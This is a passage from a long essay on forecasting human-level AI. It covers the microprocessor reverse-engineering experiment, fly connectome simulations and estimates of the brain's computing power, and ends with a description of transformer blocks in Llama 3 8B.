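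Grouping reduces the work more in larger systems. If a thousand components are arranged in groups of ten, and those groups are themselves grouped by tens, there are 111 groups and about 13 million groupings to check, whereas the number without the hierarchy has 1,928 digits. With this kind of hierarchy, the work increases roughly in proportion to the number of components.

All this depends on being able to summarise a module by a few inputs and outputs. A one-digit adder passes only the sum and the carry to the rest of a chip, so the chip's designers can ignore what happens inside the adder. Living cells have modules too, as Hartwell (1999) argued in *From molecular to modular cell biology*, but it is hard to predict what these modules do by studying their molecules in isolation. In the brain, even the boundaries between modules are uncertain. Scientific American points out that the modules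 might change from moment to moment as neurons interact in new ways. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says that biologists have a fairly satisfying account of the single neuron but do not know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain.

Koch's estimate of 10 million years therefore applies to a brain with no usable modules, and no one thinks the brain is like that. A forecaster estimating the time for a real brain would need to know how many modules it has and how cleanly they separate. Koch did not have this information, and he continued to work at an institute devoted to finding it.

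### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

The idea of applying biologists' methods to a machine was older than the microprocessor experiment. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and imagined researchers collecting identical radios, damaging them and recording which broken part went with which fault. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about a desktop computer. One researcher measures voltages on the circuit board, another records the heat from each part, and a third studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. They learn to diagnose a broken disk controller, which is useful, but they cannot explain how the computer works.

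Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this story in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, a processor found in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. They found 3,510 transistors of one type and inferred another 1,018 of a second type, which just hold a wire at a high voltage until something pulls it down. The group's simulation, built from this wiring diagram, is accurate enough to run old video games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

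The chip should have been easier to study than any brain. It is small and has no random noise, and the experimenters could record all of its activity and damage any part of it. They also already knew that the 6502, like other CPUs, fetches, decodes and executes instructions using registers and an arithmetic unit. A method that worked would have led towards that description.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. They then disabled the 3,510 transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and noted whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of about 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one.

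A neuroscientist who found 186 such neurons might mistakenly call some of them Donkey Kong neurons. No transistor in the 6502 is specific to Donkey Kong, because the games differ in their programs, which are stored in memory outside the processor. Suppose that Donkey Kong subtracts two numbers while it starts up and the other games do not. A broken transistor in the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong among these games, but it would also stop any other game that subtracts.

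The other methods also found patterns without explaining them.

| Method | What it found in the chip | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor in the area around three registers | The transistors are physically the same; the types reflect wiring |
| Tuning curves (how activity varies with a stimulus) | Some transistors switched more often at certain levels of screen brightness | None of the five examples directly controlled brightness |
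| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns in the whole group | Brains give similar results, so the pattern says little about what a system computes |
| Average activity of small areas | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality (whether one area's past helps to predict another's future) | Some correct links, such as registers affecting the accumulator, a register that holds results | It missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers in one game |
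| Reducing all activity to six components | Signals that matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | The match was recognisable because the experimenters already had a list of 25 known signals |

### Why identical parts did not help

Everyone involved knew exactly what a transistor does, but this was almost no help, because identical transistors can help store a number in one part of the chip and add two numbers in another. A transistor's job depends on its connections, the jobs of the parts it connects to, and the instruction the chip is executing. Identical parts therefore simplify only the first step of explaining a system, which is learning what each part does.

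By Koch's formula, understanding the 6502 would require checking every grouping of its 3,510 transistors. The number of groupings, the Bell number of 3,510, has about 8,350 digits, so this would take more than 8,000 years even if the rate of checking grew tenfold every year. Yet a small team designed the chip in a few years, and undergraduates learn how processors like it work. The formula only requires distinct components, and the wiring makes identical transistors distinct, so it would not help Koch to answer that the formula is meant for heterogeneous components. Engineers avoid this search because they know the chip's modules, not because its transistors are alike.

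*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responded to the experiment by defining what was missing. To reverse engineer a computation is to summarise it both faithfully and economically. The Visual6502 simulation is faithful, but it isn't economical because it includes every transistor. A description such as "This transistor is for Donkey Kong" is economical but false.

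The simulation does support Hanson's claim that people can copy a machine without understanding what it computes, provided they know its wiring and how each component behaves. An article about the experiment in Communications of the ACM concluded nearly the opposite, that people were far from duplicating the brain with electronics. That may be true, but the experiment is poor evidence for it because the experiment began with a successful duplicate of the chip.

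### Objections to the experiment

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, also published in 2017, John Krakauer and four colleagues objected to treating the games as behaviour, because nobody was playing them and the recordings covered ten seconds of start-up. They wrote that a complete record of a game with a real player would have been no better without a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer copying the machine would first note how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask which parts of the chip meet those needs.

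They had a good example from biology, the sound-locating circuit that Hallquist also described. Lloyd Jeffress proposed such a circuit in 1948. Later researchers knew from his proposal what to look for in the barn owl's brain, and they found circuits that largely matched it. It is hard to imagine anyone recognising those circuits from recordings and anatomy alone. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so knowing the task is not enough to work out how a given animal performs it.

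This objection limits what one can conclude about neuroscience, because good neuroscientists do start with hypotheses, but it doesn't affect the point about uniformity. Krakauer and colleagues recommended a theory of the task, which researchers need to understand the chip just as much as to understand the owl. Jonas and Kording had similarly said that they could have searched for adders if they had known only that processors contain them.

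Methods designed for brains may also be a poor fit for chips. Nearby neurons in the visual cortex often respond to similar features, so recording from a few of them gives information about the rest, and brains usually survive the loss of a single neuron. In the 6502, a transistor may carry a digit that can't be inferred from its neighbours, and nearly half the transistors are indispensable. Jonas and Kording accepted the need for caution in generalising from chips to brains, but pointed out that brains also contain modules that change how they route signals, and that even the primary visual cortex mixes very different cells in one place. The experiment is better evidence that the methods can produce convincing but meaningless results than that they always do.

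*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposed testing the methods on artificial networks, which are closer to brains than a microprocessor is. These networks learn, and experimenters can record and damage every unit. But nobody knows for certain what algorithm a trained network has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. The organisation Carboncopies has tried to avoid this problem with its Brain Emulation Challenge, which Randal Koene and colleagues presented in November 2025. The challenge generates synthetic brains and the data a scanner might produce from them, so researchers can compare their reconstructions with the originals.

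Researchers have also improved on damaging one part at a time, which misses any part that has a backup. Testing every combination of damaged parts would bring back the explosion in the number of experiments that Koch described. One solution is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much difference a part makes when it joins many different groups of other parts. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applied this to all the neurons and connections of a small network. In a 2025 study of simulated brain regions, *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, 1,000 random orderings for each region gave almost exactly the same results as 10,000. Sampling can therefore show which parts matter without probing most interactions, but it does not show what those parts do. In the 6502, for example, the transistors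 that distribute the clock signal would score very highly whichever video game the chip was running.

### How engineers read an unknown chip

Security researchers have a practical reason to understand chips without the designer's plans, since a manufacturer might have hidden something in them. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on how they do this. Once researchers have traced a chip's wiring, they have a set of unlabelled logic gates, which the field calls a "sea of gates".

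Researchers make progress by assuming that somebody designed the chip in a modular way. Gates with many connections to one another probably belong to the same module. The digits of one number usually go through the same calculation, so researchers look for repeated patterns of gates and for groups that share a control signal. A chain of gates that passes a carry from one digit to the next suggests an adder. Circuits that feed back into themselves may record which step of a procedure the chip has reached. Once researchers have a guess, they can compare the circuit with a library of known designs and use formal methods to prove that it is equivalent to one of them.

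This goes much further than Jonas and Kording's methods did because researchers know what kinds of module to expect. The parts are no more uniform. Even so, two decades of work have not made it routine to work out how a machine operates, even one that people built from a few standard parts. Karadağ and colleagues found that the later steps remain difficult. Few papers combine the recovered modules into an account of the algorithm, human experts still have to do the last step of working out what the algorithm is for, and nobody has automated the whole process.

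In the long essay *The Giant Hippocampus*, the independent researcher Seol (2026) argues that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that differences in cell layers between cortical areas can supply one for brains. The first claim fits the chip engineers' experience. The second is less convincing, because a thick fourth layer suggests that an area receives a lot of input but does not indicate what it computes. Seol grants that anatomy only narrows the possibilities.

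### What wiring diagrams of the fly have added

Recent work on flies is the best evidence that wiring can be more informative than the 6502 experiment implied. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a model, published in September 2024, of the optic lobe, the fly's main visual centre. The model was built using the wiring diagram and accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to which visual stimuli.

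*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) goes beyond the visual system, describing a simulation of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, joined by nearly 12 million connections. The fly's brain has thousands of types of neuron, yet the modellers gave every neuron the same equations and settings. Each simulated neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which gradually decays, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others, which the modellers inferred from the chemical each one was predicted to release. Nobody trained the network, though an earlier team had adjusted a single number, the strength of a synapse, until a taste of sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

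A model like this leaves out most of the variety among neurons that Allen and Greaves thought would slow neuroscience. Variety can even help researchers, because the chemical a neuron releases is a visible clue to its effect. Many types of neuron also recur in every fly, so results from one animal apply to the next. Identical transistors offer no such clues, so Jonas and Kording's software had to sort them by their connections.

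A working simulation is not an explanation, as the 6502 shows, but researchers have begun to use simulations to find one. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes removing simulated neurons for as long as a behaviour survives, which leaves a compact circuit that is enough to produce it. This is a step towards a concise summary, but a different order of removal might leave a different circuit, and a sudden lesion can have different effects from the lasting loss of the same cells.

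### Consequences for the fourth premise

Allen and Greaves's fourth premise was that we are coming to understand the brain slowly and will not get there by 2045. Their contrast with the computer does not support this premise. The methods they expected to work poorly on varied neurons also worked poorly on identical transistors, and engineers succeed with chips because they know how chips are organised. A gas and a 6502 microprocessor both consist of nearly identical parts. The gas has vastly more of them but is far easier to understand, because the arrangement of its parts hardly matters.

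The premise could still be true because neuroscientists have no specification of the brain's modules like the one that guided the 8087's designers. This is a more serious obstacle than the variety of neurons, and it would remain if all neurons were alike. But how long it will last is hard to predict. Jeffress had the right idea about the owl decades before anyone could confirm it, while models of the fly went from one visual centre to the whole brain and nerve cord in about two years. If AI depends on understanding the brain, a forecaster would learn more from how often researchers correctly predict what an unfamiliar circuit does than from the latest count of cell types.

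## Forecasts that count the brain's operations, from Moravec to biological anchors

Unlike Allen and Greaves, forecasters who argue from quantity measure how far computers are from matching the brain by comparing operations per second. They still need a view of how the brain works, because they have to decide how much of what happens inside a neuron matters. Their answers have moved the forecast date by decades.

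### How the sum works

Most estimates multiply four numbers:

**neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse = operations per second**

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) synapses. If the average neuron fires once a second, 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike takes one operation, adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, so the total is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, and a single Ironwood accelerator can perform about 46 times that many 8-bit operations a second.

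The assumed firing rate alone can change the estimate a hundredfold. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used about 100 as the average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and put the average in the cortex at 0.16. Earlier figures may have been so high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

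The last number, operations per spike, is much harder to settle. A neuron's dendrites can produce small local spikes, so the effect of one input may depend on which others arrive nearby at the same moment. Neuroscientists' models vary in how much of this they capture, and Carlsmith gives the amount of computation several of them require per neuron. The last column below multiplies that figure by 100 billion neurons.

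| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per arriving spike | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Integrate-and-fire (a running total with a threshold) | 5,000 to 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley (equations for the flow of charged particles) | About 1 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Deep networks trained to imitate single neurons | 10 million to 10 billion | 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ |

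Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom went further in 2008, estimating that a simulation of every molecule in the brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

Variety among neurons adds little to these totals. If each neuron had 100 settings of its own, a simulation would need to store 10¹³ extra numbers, a tenth as many as the synaptic weights, and could still use the same equations for every cell. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the average neuron is, whether or not the neurons are identical. Allen and Greaves's point about individually shaped parts therefore matters to this kind of forecast only if the shaping makes each part perform more operations.

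Carlsmith's main argument for the models that need less computation is that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Some simple models do this well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described one whose predictions for cells in the retina had a correlation of 80 per cent with the real responses. That left little to explain, because the cells' responses to repeated showings of the same film had a correlation of only 85 to 90 per cent with one another.

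However, the retina is unusually easy to test. Elsewhere, experimenters cannot record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, and they seldom know what the neuron is for. Carlsmith found that experts relied on different assumptions where this evidence was missing. Some accepted a simple model that had worked unless evidence showed that it needed more detail, while others assumed that the detail mattered until somebody showed otherwise. Much of the spread in the table comes from this disagreement about the burden of proof.

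### Moravec: the retina as a yardstick

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from what a piece of the brain accomplishes, without modelling the inside of its neurons. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

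This figure is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Moravec noted that it allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. The weak step is the scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different total.

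Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how the estimates and dates had changed over 30 years.

| Period | Operations per second | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching in brains and in circuits | About ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | The same | About 20 years, with the effort that weapons laboratories make |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
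| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold, but his date moved mostly because he changed his mind about who would pay. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the new estimate. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers.

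Moravec's hardware forecast has held up very well for one made in 1998. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, performs about 83 trillion floating-point operations a second at standard precision. It cost $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 money. However, a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind, and it needs the rest of a computer around it.

Moravec was wrong about the economics. Companies spend billions of dollars on AI computing because one trained model can serve millions of people, so the model does not have to cost less than a single worker. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he expected large computers "at the factory" to do the training and ordinary robots to receive copies. As of late 2026, the strongest models run in data centres, and a human-level robot with a $1,000 brain has not appeared, though the date he predicted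 for one is still a few years away.

### Dettmers: every neuron a network

In a 2015 blog post, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about ten million times Moravec's figure. He argued that a singularity was therefore unlikely this century. He thought Kurzweil's estimates relied on outdated neuroscience and, in particular, left out spikes in the dendrites, which experimenters had only recently shown to matter for processing information.

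Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, then the leading kind of program for image recognition. Such a network repeatedly multiplies patches of its input by a grid of weights called a filter. He gave the granule cell, a small and very common neuron of the cerebellum, a 3 × 4 × 5 filter, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. The Purkinje cell, which has about 1,000 dendrites and receives input from very many granule cells, had a 10 × 1,000 × 5 filter. He counted different kinds of neuron separately only because some are more complicated than others. Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it left out genes, proteins and learning.

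To estimate a date, he started from the fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, which reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work. Supercomputer performance would have to double 21 times to match the brain.

| Time per doubling | Year reached |
|---|---|
| About 1 year | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | 2078 |

Dettmers attributed the first date to Moore's law, but the law's usual doubling time of 18 months or two years would give a date of about 2047 or 2057. He favoured the slowest rate because connections between computers were improving slowly, and he thought even a date after 2100 might be roughly right.

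The forecast depends almost entirely on how much computation each neuron is assumed to need. With a target of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the Tianhe-2 would have been less than one doubling away. The other 20 doublings, and the decades they take, come from treating each neuron as a network.

Most of the computation in Dettmers's estimate also takes place in the cerebellum. He wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all of the important functions, and people born without a cerebellum can walk and talk, though with difficulty. A machine that could reason might not need to match the cerebellum's share of the total.

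Dettmers thought it naive to expect a simpler design to do as well as the brain. Brains use so much energy, he argued, that evolution must have optimised them ruthlessly. He granted some truth in the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds in every detail, but asked how engineers should decide which details matter. That is a fair question, though the design that uses the least energy in an animal need not be the one that takes the fewest operations on a chip.

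Dettmers's expectations for supercomputers have held up better than his conclusion about AI. By June 2025 the record on the same benchmark was about 17 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 times higher than in 2015, or one doubling every two years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach his figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s in the late 2050s. AI has improved far faster than this schedule would suggest, which casts doubt on his assumption that it had to wait for that much computing power. About 234,000 Ironwood chips would already reach 10²¹ FLOP/s at their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, though Dettmers would object, with some justification, that real programs run well below peak speed.

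He still held this view about five years later, when he wrote in a forum comment as tim_dettmers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was physically impossible on classical computers, and that hardware limits left room for perhaps another 100-fold increase in capability. But by AGI he meant a system that never makes "silly" mistakes. If AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he roughly agreed with another forecaster's more conventional dates.

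In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay that does not count the brain's operations, Dettmers argues that graphics processors stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-off gains such as lower-precision numbers, and that moving data now limits them more than arithmetic does. He says each further step in AI would need exponentially more resources, so developers had "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling left. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which he considers either already automated or seldom worth automating.

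This is a better argument than the one from 2015, because people can check it against prices and results within a few years. Models have continued to improve through 2026, but the period he allowed runs to the end of 2027. He also thinks AI can be useful without AGI. In January 2026 he described training a coding agent, a program that finds and fixes faults in software, with a small team and 32 graphics processors, and advised readers to learn to use agents in their own work.

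### Carlsmith: four ways to bound the number

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, compared four methods.

The mechanistic method is the calculation described above. Carlsmith allowed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning and other kinds of signal would probably not add much. The functional method, which Moravec used, is to find a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scale its computing needs up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave it less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

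The limit method starts from Landauer's principle in physics, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the equivalent of one floating-point operation requires erasing several bits, the brain cannot perform much more than 10²¹ of these operations a second. The argument has gaps, since a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits, but some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident in limits of this kind.

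The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts had used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not vet the figures.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. Dettmers's lower bound is at the very top of this range.

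An estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain doesn't show that this many are necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Even if 100,000 bricks could do the same job, a better design might need far fewer. FLOP/s are also only one requirement. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights and had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step.

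Carlsmith gave no date and warned that the results did not mean human-level AI was coming soon. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. If 10¹⁵ is enough, the hardware to run a human-level program has existed for years, and only the program has been missing. A human-level program running on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would confirm the estimate. Nobody has refuted it, but it is hard to refute because the absence of such a program might only mean that nobody has found the right software.

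### Cotra: from running a brain to training one

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the estimate in her 2020 report on biological anchors to forecast when developers could afford to train such a program. The report forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Longterm Wiki describes the report as one of the most cited formal attempts at this kind of forecast.

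Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra considered several biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, which is 10²⁴ operations if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest is evolution, meaning the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, which is about 10⁴¹ operations.

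The other anchors mostly fall between these. One assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Three more assume a network that uses about as much computation as a brain, and apply trends from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. These three differ in how long the system has to act before it gets feedback, which is immediate for predicting the next word but may take months for running a company. Cotra gave these three anchors most of the weight.

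Cotra then converts the training requirement into a date using three trends: computation gets cheaper, better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and developers spend more on their largest projects. If these trends together double a project's effective computation every year, each factor of ten takes 3.3 years, and the 17 factors of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors take 56 years. Cotra combined the anchors into a probability distribution over years, with a median of about 2050.

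In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two or three years, which later evidence suggests was much too slow. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. The eight-month figure is uncertain and need not apply to other tasks, but an error of that size matters more to the forecast than most disagreements about neurons.

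The lifetime anchor has had a partial test. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run by 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 20 times as many. GPT-4 could do a great deal, but it was not transformative in Cotra's sense. She had expected artificial networks to learn less efficiently than people, and gave the lifetime anchor little weight. Training runs still use far less computation than the evolution anchor, and AI progress so far gives no sign that developers will need that much.

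### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

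He also thought that new algorithms would change the requirement in ways no smooth trend could capture, and repeated an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 30 years after her report, and Moravec's 1998 forecast was also about 30 years out, although his first forecast was only ten years out.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set rough bounds rather than to pick a year, which is a more defensible use. The comparison with power is a little unfair, since more computation lets developers train larger networks and try more ideas, while more electricity does nothing unless it runs more computation. AI's progress since 2012 has followed the growth of computation closely enough to support Moravec's general claim that hardware sets the pace. But Yudkowsky was right that a brain estimate cannot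 supply the date, and the speed of algorithmic progress since 2020 has strengthened his point.

### The calculator chip

Byrnes's more specific objection to the high estimates is that simulating neurons could be a wasteful way to run the brain's learning algorithm. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor. The laptop could get the same answer with vastly less work by multiplying the numbers directly.

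In a December 2025 update, Byrnes added the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers, using emulators that were good enough, though particular games sometimes needed patches. Clock speed is a crude measure, but giving up perfect fidelity reduced the speed required by a factor of about 120.

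This weakens Dettmers's estimate more than the others. A neuron's complexity determines how much computation it takes to copy the neuron, but the job the neuron does for the brain may be much simpler. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum may be largely a way of coping with slow signals, a problem that chips do not have. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, he concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s was more than enough for a human-level AGI at human speed, and gave a 75 per cent chance that one RTX 4090 could run it. He assumed that somebody already knew how to build the AGI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

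The argument depends heavily on that assumption. A programmer can replace the simulated calculator with a single multiplication only after learning that the chip multiplies. Byrnes allowed for a reduction of perhaps a factor of 100 from understanding the brain's algorithm, but admitted that he gave no justification for the number. Training might also find an algorithm that takes more computation than the brain's. The calculator example shows that detailed simulations overstate the computation needed, but it doesn't show by how much.

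Yudkowsky guessed even lower in a conversation that Byrnes quotes, saying that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Critics answered that the chip could not perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video, and Byrnes doubted that its maximum of 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge of the world. People who all accept that brains compute can still disagree by many orders of magnitude about how much hardware human-level intelligence needs.

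### Does a faster component mean faster thought?

A dispute in 2025 was about the speed of thought rather than the amount of computation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares pointed out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about 100 times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, they argued, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

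Some readers objected that 1,000 was far too low. One spike reaches about 1,000 synapses, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit floating-point numbers has about 5,000 gates, or 20,000 transistors. By that count, with one multiplication per synapse, a single spike could correspond to 20 million transistor operations.

Others replied that speed depends on how many steps have to happen one after another. A thousand circuits can do a thousand multiplications at the same time, in about eight ticks of a processor's clock. Adding the results in pairs takes ten more rounds, so the whole job could fit within about 100 ticks. The brain's chains of steps must also be short, because a person can recognise an object in about a fifth of a second, during which a neuron firing 100 times a second fires only 20 times.

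The reply is right about what is possible, but doing everything at once takes a lot of hardware. Running a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain 10,000 times faster takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 2,200 Ironwood chips at peak speed. The chips would also have to exchange their results within a millionth of a second, because the hundredth of a second between a fast neuron's spikes would shrink by the same factor. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, and network equipment adds further delay. Transistors are therefore fast enough to allow very fast thought, but that doesn't show that any particular machine will achieve it.

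### What forecasters argue from in 2026

Recent forecasts depend much less on the brain, because there are now capable AI systems to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the forecasters, assuming that such AI arrives this century. This milestone is defined by AI's performance at work, so people can judge whether it has been reached without estimating how many operations the brain performs.

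The panel answered in April and May, before many of the year's advances in mathematics. Those advances were a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics may not predict progress in other fields, since a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can check a business plan or a biological theory.

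In a debate that Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasters are still a decade or more apart, but a better count of the brain's operations would do little to narrow the gap, because the hardware is already within the range that Carlsmith thought sufficient. They disagree about how quickly success at some tasks will spread to the rest.

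## Language models: a repeated design that becomes specialised through training

Allen and Greaves's third premise was that nobody could write human-level software without a deep scientific understanding of the brain. Large language models, which learn from text by predicting what comes next, are the best test of that premise so far. Most are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Transformers use an old idea from neuroscience, that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections, but their design does not depend on how types of neuron differ or on what any brain region does.

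### One block, repeated

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block begins with an attention step, which updates each token's list using the tokens before it. This step calculates how relevant each earlier token is, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and adds information from each earlier token in proportion to its share. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the list for "it" might receive a lot of information from "dog". A feed-forward step then puts each token's list through a layer of artificial neurons. Microsoft researcher Nicolò Fusi says in the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026) that much of a model's knowledge is stored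 in this step.

After the last block, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The weights start out random, so at first the blocks differ only by chance.

Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with the same layout, and they hold most of its 8 billion weights.

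| Part of Llama 3 8B | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step, one block | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 42 million |
| Feed-forward step, one block | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176 million |
| All 32 blocks | 32 × 218 million | 7.0 billion |
| Tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.1 billion |
| Whole model | | 8.0 billion |

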